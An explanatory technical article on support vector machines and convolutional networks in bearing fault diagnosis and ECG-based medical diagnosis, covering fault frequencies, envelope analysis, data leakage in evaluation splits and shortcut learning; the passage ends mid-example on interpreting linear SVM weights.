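# Explaining Support Vector Machines and Convolutional Networks in Machine Fault Diagnosis and Medical Diagnosis

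## How a sensor signal becomes a diagnosis

Fault diagnosis means finding out what is wrong with a machine or a patient from outside measurements. In industry the most studied subject is the rolling bearing, the ring of steel balls that carries a turning shaft. *HUST bearing* (Nguyen and Hoang, 2023) reports that bearings account for nearly half of the common faults in electric motors. In medicine a close counterpart is the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers in both fields train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to label new ones. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that compares the new case with selected training cases. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides learned filters along the signal. Both can perform very well on test data, but they return only a label and a score, without a reason. An engineer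 deciding whether to stop a turbine, or a cardiologist deciding whether to treat a patient, usually wants the reason too.

### A cracked ring and its frequencies

A ball bearing has an outer ring, which normally sits still in its housing, an inner ring, which turns with the shaft, and balls that roll between them. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) describes how a small crack in the outer ring produces a vibration signal. Each ball strikes the crack as it rolls over, making the bearing and the parts attached to it vibrate. A vibration sensor on the housing therefore records short bursts at regular intervals.

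Geometry fixes the interval. Write f_r for the shaft's turns per second, n for the number of balls, d for their diameter, D for the diameter of the circle through their centres, and φ for the angle at which they press on the rings. A ball that rolls between a still ring and a turning one travels at half the speed of the surface that drives it. The whole set of balls therefore circles the bearing at a little under half the shaft's rate, (f_r/2)(1 − (d/D) cos φ). Each of the n balls meets the crack once per circuit, which gives the ball pass frequency of the outer ring:

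BPFO = (n/2) · f_r · (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

A crack in the inner ring turns with the shaft, so it meets the balls at the shaft's rate minus theirs. The subtraction turns the minus sign into a plus:

BPFI = (n/2) · f_r · (1 + (d/D) cos φ)

One of the bearings in Nguyen and Hoang's data set, the type 6208, has 9 balls of 12 mm diameter on a 60 mm circle, so d/D = 0.2, and φ = 0. At 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), the shaft turns 25 times a second and the balls circle 10 times a second. The balls therefore strike a crack in the outer ring 9 × 10 = 90 times a second and a crack in the inner ring 9 × (25 − 10) = 135 times.

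| Shaft speed | f_r | Outer-ring fault (BPFO) | Inner-ring fault (BPFI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 rpm | 25 Hz | 90 Hz | 135 Hz |
| 900 rpm | 15 Hz | 54 Hz | 81 Hz |
| Any speed, as a multiple of f_r | 1 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Fault frequencies depend on the bearing's geometry, so they have to be calculated for each bearing. The bearing studied in *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* (Alam, Ahsan and Raman, 2025) has eight rolling elements, each 6.75 mm in diameter, on a 28.55 mm pitch circle. With φ = 0 again, its fault frequencies at 1,500 rpm are about 76 Hz for the outer race and 124 Hz for the inner race.

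Real bearings deviate slightly from the formulas because the balls slip as well as roll. Decker and colleagues allow for a deviation of up to 2%, so the 90 Hz fault may appear anywhere from 88.2 to 91.8 Hz. An inner-ring crack produces a more complicated signal than an outer-ring one. The load is heavier on one side of the bearing, and the crack passes through that side once per shaft rotation, so the impacts strengthen and weaken at the same rate. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) describes this as amplitude modulation, the same effect that carries sound on AM radio. It adds side peaks one shaft rate above and below the main peak, here at 110 and 160 Hz.

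### Envelope analysis

The ordinary frequency spectrum of the recording often shows nothing clear at 90 Hz because the fault frequency combines with the resonance of the whole system, as *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (2023) explains. The crack determines only how often something strikes the machine. The machine rings at its own frequency, perhaps several thousand hertz, so most of the energy lies around that frequency. Envelope analysis, the classical procedure used in *Identification of fault frequency variation in the envelope spectrum* (2024), recovers the rate of the blows from the outline of the signal.

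1. Choose the band of frequencies in which the machine rings, and filter out everything else.
2. Compute the outline. The Hilbert transform shifts each frequency in the signal s(t) by a quarter of a cycle and yields a companion signal h(t). The envelope is E(t) = √(s(t)² + h(t)²). The fast ringing drops out and one hump remains for each blow.
3. Take the Fourier transform of E(t), which splits it into frequencies. The result is the envelope spectrum.
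4. Look for peaks at the fault frequency and its multiples: 90, 180 and 270 Hz for the outer-ring crack. Because of slip, the engineer searches a small range around each computed value and takes the highest point.

The length of a recording limits how well its spectrum can separate nearby frequencies. Nguyen and Hoang sampled vibration 51,200 times a second and, for their main classification tests, cut the signal into segments of 2,048 samples. Each segment lasts 40 milliseconds, or one turn of the shaft at 1,500 rpm, so the points in its spectrum are 25 Hz apart. At that speed, a damaged ball in the 6208 bearing produces a vibration frequency of 120 Hz, only 15 Hz from that of an inner-ring fault. For a later set of tests, they doubled the segment length to tell the two faults apart.

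When the shaft speed changes, the fault frequency changes with it and the peak smears. Resampling the signal at equal angles of shaft rotation instead of equal times corrects this. Frequencies are then multiples of the shaft rate, so the outer-ring fault stays at 3.6 at any speed.

The method misses some faults even when the shaft speed is steady. Decker and colleagues used it in a simple rule that flagged a fault when the share of envelope energy at the BPFO and its multiples passed a threshold. On recordings of artificially damaged and healthy bearings at 1,500 rpm, with the threshold tuned to that data, the rule detected 81.5% of the outer-ring faults. They also show a recording from a bearing with a real outer-ring fault whose envelope spectrum has no strong peak at the expected frequencies. Such misses are a major reason to train a classifier instead.

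### Measured features into a support vector machine

On the older of the two routes an engineer first boils the recording down to a few measured features, quantities that a known formula yields from the signal. The root mean square, √(mean of x²), gives the overall strength of the vibration. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, is about 3 for plain random noise and rises when sharp bursts stand out. The height of the envelope spectrum at 90 Hz is a measured feature too. The thousands of samples in the recording become a short list of numbers, x, and the SVM computes a score from it:

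f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x) + b

Here x_i is the list of features for training recording i, and the kernel k measures how similar two lists are. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x_i, x) = exp(−γ‖x_i − x‖²). It equals 1 when the lists are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, faster for a larger γ. The weight α_i is positive if recording i came from a faulty bearing and negative if it came from a healthy one. (Many texts keep α_i positive and write α_i y_i, with y_i = +1 or −1 for the class.) The term b is a constant offset. The SVM classifies a recording as faulty if f(x) is positive and healthy if it is negative.

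Training sets the weights. The boundary between the classes is where f(x) = 0, and *Classic machine learning methods* (2023) defines the margin as the distance from that boundary to the closest training cases. An SVM balances a wide margin against a penalty for each case that ends up inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. *Adaptive Measurement Allocation for Learning Kernelized SVMs Under Noisy Observations* (Miroszewski, 2026) gives the resulting conditions on the weights. A training case beyond the margin gets a weight of exactly zero, a case on the margin gets a weight up to a ceiling C, and a case that violates the margin gets C itself. The cases with non-zero weights are the support vectors. Deleting all the other cases and retraining would give the same classifier.

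In an invented example, the two features are the scaled envelope heights at 90 Hz and 135 Hz. There are two support vectors, a healthy case at (0, 0) with weight −1 and an outer-ring fault at (2, 0) with weight +1. With γ = 0.5 and b = 0, a new recording at (1.5, 0) has a similarity of 0.32 to the healthy case and 0.88 to the faulty one. This gives f(x) = 0.88 − 0.32 = 0.56, which is positive, so the label is "faulty".

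One such formula separates only two classes, so engineers train several to distinguish healthy, inner-ring and outer-ring cases. They can train one formula to separate each class from the rest, or one for each pair of classes and choose the label by vote. The choice affects how a diagnosis can be explained, because each label has its own formula in the first method but depends on the votes of several formulas in the second.

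The choice of features matters more. Nguyen and Hoang trained a linear SVM, whose kernel is a plain dot product, to tell seven bearing conditions apart. It classified 46.69% of cases correctly with five features of the raw signal, including kurtosis and root mean square, and 100% with five features of the frequency spectrum. However, they drew overlapping segments at random for training and testing, which inflates any classifier's accuracy. Kurtosis reflects the presence of sharp bursts but not how often they occur. The five spectral features are summaries, such as the average frequency and its spread, rather than fault frequencies, so even a complete explanation of this SVM would not mention the rate at which balls hit a crack.

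### The signal itself into a convolutional network

With a CNN, nobody has to choose features. Decker and colleagues cut recordings from a public collection at Paderborn University into pieces of 16,000 samples, a quarter of a second each, scaled the values to between −1 and 1, and trained a CNN directly on the pieces. In the running example, a piece that long would hold about 22 blows at 1,500 rpm.

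The basic part of a CNN is the filter, a short row of weights w_1 to w_m. The network lays the row over the first m samples, multiplies each sample by the weight above it, adds up the products and a constant c, and, in the usual design, replaces a negative total with zero. Then it moves the row along and repeats:

z_t = max(0, w_1 x_(t+1) + … + w_m x_(t+m) + c)

The series of results z_t is a feature map, with high values wherever the signal resembles the shape of the filter. One layer has many filters, so it produces many maps. Pooling then shortens each map, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small group of neighbours. The next layer runs new filters over the shortened maps, and later layers repeat the process. Finally, the network combines what remains into one score per class and usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

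At Paderborn's 64,000 samples a second, a filter of 64 weights spans one millisecond, enough for part of a single burst. Blows at 90 Hz are about 711 samples apart, so only deeper layers, where each value condenses a long stretch of signal, can respond to the spacing that an engineer would measure. Training adjusts every weight to reduce errors on labelled recordings, without any instruction to respond to spacing. The numbers in the maps are learned features with no unit or name, and one of them may track the pitch of the ringing, the gap between blows or a hum from the power supply.

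Engineers can also give a CNN an image of the signal's frequencies over time. Nguyen and Hoang made 64 by 64 pixel images and trained a CNN with two layers of 5 by 5 filters, which reached 95.92%. An SVM on the same pixels reached 97.83%. That SVM had 4,096 pixel inputs instead of the usual measured features, so being an SVM does not make its formula easier to read. Some networks combine signals with measured features. Alam and colleagues run separate CNN branches on two motor-current signals and one vibration signal, and add another branch that receives the envelope heights at the BPFO and BPFI.

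### The electrocardiogram

The 12-lead ECG is the heart's equivalent of the bearing recording. Ten electrodes on the limbs and chest pick up voltages, which the machine combines into twelve traces, or leads, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different direction. A standard recording lasts ten seconds. Each normal beat produces the same sequence of waves. The P wave appears as electrical activation spreads through the atria, the upper chambers. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike, appears as the ventricles activate, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping. The T wave follows as the ventricles recover.

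Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, lay out how a clinician reads the trace.

- Rate comes from the distance between spikes.
- Rhythm comes from whether a P wave precedes each QRS complex at a steady pace. Missing P waves with irregular spikes point to atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the atria quiver instead of beating.
- Intervals come next. From the start of P to the start of QRS, 120 to 200 milliseconds is normal, and a longer gap suggests slow conduction between the chambers. A QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds suggests a block in the wiring of the ventricles.
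- The stretch between QRS and T, the ST segment, may sit too high in neighbouring leads, which is a sign of a heart attack. The leads involved help to locate the blocked artery: elevation in leads II, III and aVF usually means the right coronary artery.

Like the BPFO, the PR interval is a quantity with a unit and a known physical cause. But a patient's normal intervals cannot be calculated from the dimensions of the heart, so the limits come from measurements on many people. Some of these limits differ between men and women.

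The same two methods turn an ECG into a diagnosis. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) describes early systems that fed intervals, amplitudes and other hand-made features to SVMs and other classical methods, and later CNNs that took the waveform itself as input. Transformers, a network design that relates distant parts of a signal to one another, have since become the dominant approach to ECGs. A ten-second, twelve-lead ECG sampled 250 times a second contains 30,000 numbers, and a network that takes them as input needs no separate step to compute the PR interval.

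### What counts as an explanation

Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, distinguish two kinds of explanation. An intrinsic explanation comes from the structure of a classifier designed to be simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few named features. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, without changing the classifier. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reliability Through Interpretability*, found 175 publications on post-hoc explanation for fault diagnosis and a little over 30 on intrinsic explanation, which they call "ante-hoc".

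Much post-hoc work produces attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to one decision. An SVM with four measured features gets four scores, and an engineer can directly read how much kurtosis or the height of the spectrum at 90 Hz contributed. A CNN on 16,000 raw samples gets 16,000 scores, which software draws over the signal as a coloured heat map. Decker and colleagues found that a heat map over a raw vibration signal gives an engineer almost no useful information, since no single sample means anything by itself.

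An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier computes, and plausible if it looks right to an expert. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as in this invented example. All the faulty bearings in a training set ran on one test rig, whose power supply added a faint 50 Hz hum to the recordings, and the CNN has learned to detect the hum. An engineer makes a heat map with a method that multiplies each sample's score by the sample's own value, so it tends to highlight large samples even if they matter little to the network. The largest samples come from the impacts at the crack. The map therefore highlights 90 bursts a second, where a bearing specialist would expect them, and the specialist approves it. Yet the label changes to "healthy" if the engineer filters out the hum, and stays "faulty" if the engineer erases the bursts and leaves the hum.

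A faithful map of the same decision would colour the hum evenly and look like a malfunction. Chen and colleagues note that researchers commonly judge explanations by whether the highlighted features agree with expert knowledge, and warn that explanations judged this way may not reflect the model's actual reasons. For this network, that check would lead researchers to accept the misleading map and reject the accurate one.

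## Why a high accuracy score does not show what a classifier relies on

The CNN that responds to a power-supply hum could score 100% if the test recordings come from the same rigs as the training recordings. An engineer could look for the mistake in the trained classifier or in its test results.

### What the weights refer to

Anyone with the model file can print every number in a trained SVM or CNN, but most of these numbers do not correspond to anything an engineer measures.

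An SVM's weights belong to training recordings. A printout might show 0.8 for recording 212 and −1 for recording 305, with no entry for kurtosis or for the height of the envelope spectrum at 90 Hz. The RBF kernel also lumps all the differences between two recordings into a single distance. Take the stored outer-ring fault at (2, 0) from the two-feature example. A new recording at (1.5, 0) is weaker at 90 Hz, while one at (2, 0.5) has extra energy at 135 Hz. Both lie 0.5 away from the stored case, so both get a similarity of 0.88, and that number does not reveal which frequency made the difference. (A linear SVM is easier to read, because its sum over cases reduces to one weight per feature.)

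A CNN's weights belong to its filters and to the connections between its layers. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) uses WDCNN, a standard vibration network whose first layer has unusually wide filters. For an input of 12,000 samples, the network has about 172,000 parameters, and none of its filters has a name. Swapping two filters in the same layer, along with the weights that process their outputs, would not change the network's scores for any recording. *Ensuring medical AI safety* notes that this leaves a network's reasoning obscure to clinicians and developers.

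Hybrid designs, including one applied to bearings in 2025, train a CNN and then pass the numbers from one of its last layers to an SVM. Both gaps then apply, because the support vectors are training recordings described by learned features. Even if an engineer worked out that a new recording got its label because it resembled a training recording in learned feature 37, the engineer would still have to find out what feature 37 responds to.

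In fault diagnosis, test data often differ from the data a classifier will handle later, so even 99% accuracy on the test is not a good reason to ignore how it chooses its labels. When the data are similar, it is fair to argue that its reasons matter little.

### Segments, conditions and bearings

To measure accuracy, researchers train a classifier on some recordings and test it on the others. Vieira and colleagues use 17 bearings from the Paderborn collection, some healthy and others with damage that developed in operation. Each bearing was recorded 20 times under each of four operating conditions, which are combinations of speed, load torque and radial force. That makes 80 recordings per bearing, and a researcher can divide the recordings between training and testing in four ways.

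- A segment-wise split cuts each recording into pieces and puts some pieces in training and others in testing.
- A repetition-wise split keeps recordings whole, but tests on repeats of the same bearing under the same condition.
- A condition-wise split trains on some speeds and loads and tests on others, still with the same bearings.
- A bearing-wise split puts all the recordings of a bearing on one side only.

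A plant that installs a classifier will use it on bearings that were not in the training data, and only the bearing-wise split imitates this. The other splits cause data leakage, meaning that training and test data share information that will be absent in use, in this case the identity of the bearing. Every bearing, in its particular mounting, has small peculiarities that show up in the vibration. Each Paderborn bearing also has a single label throughout, so a classifier that can tell the bearings apart only has to associate each one with its label and does not need to detect faults.

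Condition-wise splits are less strict than they look, because the training and test data come from the same bearing. Researchers often choose these splits in the belief that a change of speed or load makes the test realistic. The change does alter the signal, but the bearing's peculiarities may remain in it.

Most studies in this literature use leaky splits. Vieira and colleagues searched *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, a leading journal in the field, for 2025 papers on bearing diagnosis with machine learning. From 195 results they picked ten at random that trained and tested within one data set, then added eight papers from other journals. Eight of the 18 split their data at random, nine split by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. Sixteen reported results of 98% or more, including five that reported 100%. The sample is small and only partly random, but older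 reviews found the same problem. Vieira and colleagues cite one that covered work from 2008 to 2020 and found that 40 of 41 studies on the Case Western Reserve University data, the most popular bearing benchmark, were open to bias from leakage. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* reviewed 55 studies on the Paderborn data and concluded that ten probably had leakage and only six had dealt with it properly.

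### A simulation with a known ceiling

With real bearings, nobody knows the best possible score, so a suspiciously good result is hard to prove wrong. Vieira and colleagues therefore simulated a case in which they could calculate that score, using 48 bearings, 24 healthy and 24 faulty, with 40 samples from each. Each sample has 51 numbers. Three are signs of a fault and average 1.5 in faulty bearings and 0 in healthy ones. The other 48 are identity features, one for each bearing, and have no connection with faults. A bearing's own identity feature averages 8. Every number also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

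The best way to use the three fault features is to average them and call the bearing faulty if the average exceeds 0.75, halfway between the class means of 0 and 1.5. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, so the threshold is 0.75√3 ≈ 1.30 standard deviations from either mean. A normal distribution has 90.30% of its mass on the correct side of such a threshold, so no classifier that relies on the fault features alone can exceed that accuracy.

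The team trained two simple classifiers, logistic regression and a decision tree, on data from varying numbers of bearings. On new samples from the training bearings, both scored above the highest accuracy possible without the identity features, which means both must have used those features. An identity feature stands out from the noise by eight standard deviations and a fault feature by only one and a half, so the bearing is much easier to detect than the fault.

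Leakage also reversed the ranking of the two classifiers. Logistic regression scored higher on the leaked test, but with four or more training bearings the decision tree scored higher on unseen bearings. Training on more bearings raised the scores on unseen bearings and reduced the effect of leakage, presumably because a rule that identifies one bearing helps less as the number of bearings grows.

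### One network, several tests

Several teams had already shown that scores on real data fall sharply when the training and test data are split more strictly. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) reports two such results on the Case Western data. In one, the accuracy of convolutional networks fell from 95% to 53% when the researchers split the data by fault size instead of motor load. Splitting this dataset by fault size nearly separates the bearings used for training from those used for testing. In the other, the accuracy of naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, fell from 85.8% to 69.5%. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals* reports drops of more than 40% with six common diagnosis methods, all built on classical statistics, so the problem is not limited to deep networks.

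The lower scores in these comparisons might reflect poorer training rather than the removal of leakage. Holding out bearings for testing leaves fewer to train on, and classifiers generally do better with more varied training data.

Vieira and colleagues trained a network once and changed only the test recordings, so any difference in score had to come from them. They did this with the Paderborn data, the Case Western data and a University of Ottawa collection of 20 bearings. They used the WDCNN with fixed, untuned settings and gave it the raw signal, its frequency spectrum or its envelope spectrum.

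For Paderborn, the network trained on three of the four operating conditions, 15 of the 20 repetitions, and the first three quarters of each recording. The remaining data from the training bearings could then serve as a leaked test set. For Case Western, each network trained on three recordings, one for each fault type, all with the same fault size and load.

Their measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random recording with a given fault gets a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Macro AUROC is the unweighted average over the fault types. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on how common faults are in the data. If nine in ten recordings are faulty, a classifier that calls every recording faulty has an accuracy of 90% but an AUROC of 50%.

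| Data set | Test recordings | Raw signal | Spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paderborn | Unseen bearings | 54.20% | 59.74% | 74.18% |
| Paderborn | Training bearings, new operating condition | 84.80% | 90.20% | 84.50% |
| Paderborn | Training bearings, new repetition | 99.65% | 100% | 100% |
| Paderborn | Held-back part of the training recordings | 99.65% | 100% | 100% |
| Ottawa | Unseen bearings | 86.36% | 89.38% | 85.85% |
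| Ottawa | Some recordings from training bearings | 89.75% | 94.44% | 93.68% |
| Ottawa | Held-back part of the training recordings | 99.94% | 100% | 100% |
| Case Western | Unseen bearings | 63.17% | 64.34% | 63.89% |
| Case Western | Training bearings, new load | 100% | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Case Western | Held-back part of the training recordings | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On Paderborn's raw signals, the same network with the same weights is nearly perfect on one test and little better than guessing on another, so poorer training cannot explain the gap. Training does affect scores on unseen bearings, though. In a separate check, the team varied the number of training bearings while keeping the number of training samples about the same, and scores on unseen bearings rose with the number of training bearings in all three collections.

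Leaking training bearings into the test set raises accuracy least for Ottawa. Only part of that test set was leaked, because the team replaced some of its recordings with an equal number of severe-fault recordings from the training bearings. The Ottawa experimenters had also recorded each bearing three times, first healthy and then with a weak and a strong fault, so a bearing's identity does not determine its label. The Case Western comparison isolates the effect of leakage least well of the three. Each faulty bearing there has only one fault size, so the unseen bearings also had unfamiliar fault sizes, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

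Leakage also hid the advantage of the envelope spectrum over the raw signal, which matters for explanation because the envelope spectrum is the input that an engineer can read. On unseen Paderborn bearings, the envelope spectrum scored 20 points higher, but on the leakiest tests the two scored practically the same. A researcher who ran only those tests would have no reason to prefer the envelope spectrum.

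The team also took the learned features with the largest weights in the final layer of one Case Western network and compared their values across all the bearings. Recordings of a training bearing at other loads gave nearly the same values as the training recording. For inner-ring and outer-ring faults, other bearings with the same fault gave inconsistent values. The features for ball faults were more consistent across bearings, but other kinds of fault also activated them. The network had apparently learned mostly the signal patterns specific to its three training bearings. It still detected inner-ring faults well on unseen bearings, with an AUROC of 94.8%, but its AUROC for outer-ring faults was only 53.9%.

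### Scores on unseen bearings

For their main results, Vieira and colleagues tuned each classifier and then tested it on 100 different divisions of the data. The Ottawa and Paderborn divisions were strictly bearing-wise. Case Western has only two healthy bearings, one at each end of the motor, so the team trained on healthy signals from one end and tested on those from the other. Besides the CNN, they tested an SVM and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The SVM and random forest received measured features such as root mean square, kurtosis and the envelope heights at the fault frequencies and their multiples.

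| Classifier and input | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, raw signal | 90.69% | 55.08% | 63.22% |
| CNN, spectrum | 93.12% | 63.93% | 70.90% |
| CNN, envelope spectrum | 89.86% | 79.56% | 74.51% |
| Random forest, measured features | 85.58% | 69.76% | 84.25% |
| SVM, measured features | 81.33% | 64.41% | 75.49% |

No classifier performs best on every dataset. The CNN does best on Ottawa, the dataset with the most combinations of bearing and health state. On Case Western, the random forest outperforms every version of the CNN by about ten points or more, and the SVM also does slightly better than the CNN. The results also vary a lot from one division of the data to the next, with a standard deviation of 4 points for the best Ottawa result and 13 for the best Paderborn result.

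Even a classifier with the best average score can perform poorly on some faults. If an engineer sets the alarm threshold so that the Ottawa CNN catches 90% of each kind of fault, the CNN raises a false alarm on 6.53% of the recordings without an inner-ring fault, which a plant might tolerate. For faults in the cage, the part that holds the balls apart, the false alarm rate is 46.30%. On Paderborn, the best CNN has a false alarm rate of 60.15% for outer-ring faults.

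A score near 100% is not proof of leakage, so the reader has to check how each paper divided its data. The original Paderborn study reported 98.3% accuracy with what seems to be a proper bearing-wise split, and a few later studies also report strong results, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results. In *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Jachymczyk and Lalik set up six fixed transfer tests on the Case Western and Paderborn data, keeping each recording entirely on one side of the split. Classifiers scored close to the maximum on some of the tests and much lower on others.

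### The same patient on both sides

Medical data have the same structure, with patients in place of bearings. A patient may have several ECGs on file, and each recording yields many similar segments. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review, warns that a model can learn the characteristics of the patient instead of the disease if the patient's ECGs fall on both sides of the split. Splitting by date or by recording is the medical version of the condition-wise split, because it does not guarantee separate patients. The review notes that some studies report only that they split in one of these ways.

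The problem is widespread in studies of the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* examined 63 studies that used deep networks to identify a clinical disorder and found that only 17 had clearly kept each person's data in either the training set or the test set. In brain imaging, the segment is a slice, one of the flat pictures that make up a three-dimensional scan. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* lists studies of Alzheimer's disease that put slices of the same brain in both sets and reported accuracies of 95% to 98%. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes a lung-scan study of 110 patients that reached 81.3% to 83.1% accuracy when it split the data by patient and higher accuracy when it split by slice.

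Sau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) report a careful test of an ECG classifier in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence from other atrial tachycardia*. They trained a CNN to tell a common form of atrial flutter, a fast, regular rhythm in the upper chambers of the heart, from similar rhythm disorders that are harder to treat. The correct labels came from an invasive examination of the heart. They trained the CNN on 13,500 five-second segments from 231 patients and tested it on 57 other patients. They used only one segment from each test patient, because neighbouring segments of such a rhythm are nearly identical. The CNN was right in 86% of cases, against a median of 79% for specialists who read the same ECGs. With so few test patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 95%. Testing on thousands of near-identical segments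 would have made this interval misleadingly narrow.

### Cues that survive a careful split

Keeping each bearing or patient in only the training set or the test set removes one false cue, the identity of the individual, but leaves any cue shared by a whole class. Vieira and colleagues give the example of a data set in which all the fault recordings contain some interference that the healthy ones lack. The 50 Hz hum is such a case. A bearing-wise split would not expose it, because the recordings of every faulty bearing in the test set would contain it too.

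A cue like this is called a shortcut when a classifier relies on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces shortcuts to two sources. Some come from real correlations in the world. For example, water birds appear in front of water more often than land birds do. Others, like the hum, come from the way people collected the data. Training does not prevent either kind, because it rewards correct labels however the classifier reaches them. A classifier tends to learn a shortcut when the shortcut is simpler or less noisy than the real sign, as in the simulation. The survey also mentions models that predicted product quality in sheet metal manufacturing by relying on production speed instead of the forces that mattered.

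A classifier can score highly on speech tests for Alzheimer's disease without relying on the patients' speech. In these tests, people describe a picture and researchers train a classifier on the audio, often using the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of such recordings. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, got 97.2% accuracy on the corpus with a pretrained speech network. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's body language. The team grew suspicious because accuracy on similar data sets was around 80%. They trained a network on only the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's voice, and it still identified the patients with 83.1% accuracy. When they removed all the speech and trained on the pauses, accuracy rose to 98.9%.

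The network was evidently using background noise or something else about the recording conditions. On the silences in a Mandarin collection, the same method reached only 57.3%. After the team removed steady noise from the Pitt recordings and evened out the volume, accuracy on the silences fell to 63.1%, and accuracy on the full recordings fell to 82%, in line with the other data sets. The team had kept each participant's recordings in either the training set or the test set, but this did not prevent the problem. Simpler inputs did not prevent it either, since a classical method using standard acoustic measurements of the silences reached 87.6%.

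In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a network that detects pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. According to Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, the network relied on hospital-specific markers in the images, which predicted pneumonia without showing anything about the lungs. They add that validation and test data often contain the same false correlation as the training data, so the score stays high until the classifier is used at a new site.

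*Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment with real X-rays and correct disease labels, in which the X-rays were selected so that each disease class had its own type of image acquisition. The network reached 97.9% accuracy on validation data with the same link between disease and acquisition type, and about 40% on test data without it. The experimenters made the link perfect on purpose, so these figures show what can happen in an extreme case rather than what usually happens.

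A feature with a weaker link to the diagnosis can also bias a classifier. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, which uses light pulses and ultrasound to image blood and tissue. They used scans of 295 people, 153 of them with narrowed leg arteries, from two devices of the same model. Each device left its own traces in the images, such as streaks from broken sensors. After the team corrected the traces they could identify, a CNN could still identify the device with an AUROC of 1.0. Given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, it reached 0.98. The AUROC for detecting the disease was much lower, at about 0.77.

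The team then varied how strongly device and disease were correlated in the training data. For groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.5 means that three quarters of the people scanned on one device are patients, compared with one quarter on the other. The disease classifier trained at this correlation did well on test data with the same correlation and worse as that correlation weakened or reversed. It tended to classify people scanned on one device as ill and those scanned on the other as healthy. This bias was already present at a correlation of 0.25, while classifiers trained on balanced data treated the two devices alike. The devices were different versions of the same model, so two identical ones might differ less. The case is still closely parallel to that of the bearings, because a network can detect the individual device, like the individual bearing, more easily than the disorder.

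In other cases the shortcut is a trace of what a doctor has already done. *SHORTKIT-ML* mentions networks that used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung. Drains treat the condition, so a network that relies on them will do worst on the patients who still need one. In skin images, *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a classifier that rated several harmless moles as more likely to be melanoma because of surgical pen marks next to them. This significantly reduced its specificity, the share of harmless cases it labels correctly.

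Shortcuts based on real correlations are the hardest to remove, because cleaner data collection would not get rid of them. In March 2026, the University of Warwick announced a study of more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. The classifiers predicted molecular features of a tumour, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene, from microscope images. BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability, another genetic change, and a classifier can learn to detect that combination instead of the mutation itself. Overall accuracy was just over 80%, but the tumour grade that pathologists already assign gave about 75% on its own. When the researchers tested within a single subgroup, such as high-grade breast cancers, accuracy fell substantially. Such a test works only for a feature that somebody has thought of and recorded for each patient, so researchers also use explanations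 to look for shortcuts that nobody suspected.

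## Explaining a support vector machine from its own formula

An SVM is a good place to begin that search because its whole computation fits on one line: f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x) + b. An explanation derived from this formula is faithful to the SVM, but an engineer can still draw a false conclusion from it about the machine being diagnosed, even with the simplest kernel.

### Weights that point to the wrong sensor

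With a linear kernel, the sum over support vectors collapses into one weight per feature:

f(x) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d + b, with w_j = Σ α_i x_ij

Here x_ij is feature j of support vector i. If all the features have the same scale, it is tempting to treat a large weight as a sign that the feature carries evidence of the fault. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this fails. They write about brain recordings, where a surgeon might use such weights to decide which tissue to spare, but their first example works just as well for a machine. Suppose that sensor 1 sits on the bearing housing and picks up the fault signal s plus the rumble d of a nearby pump. Sensor 2 sits on the pump and picks up only the rumble:

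x_1 = s + d
x_2 = d

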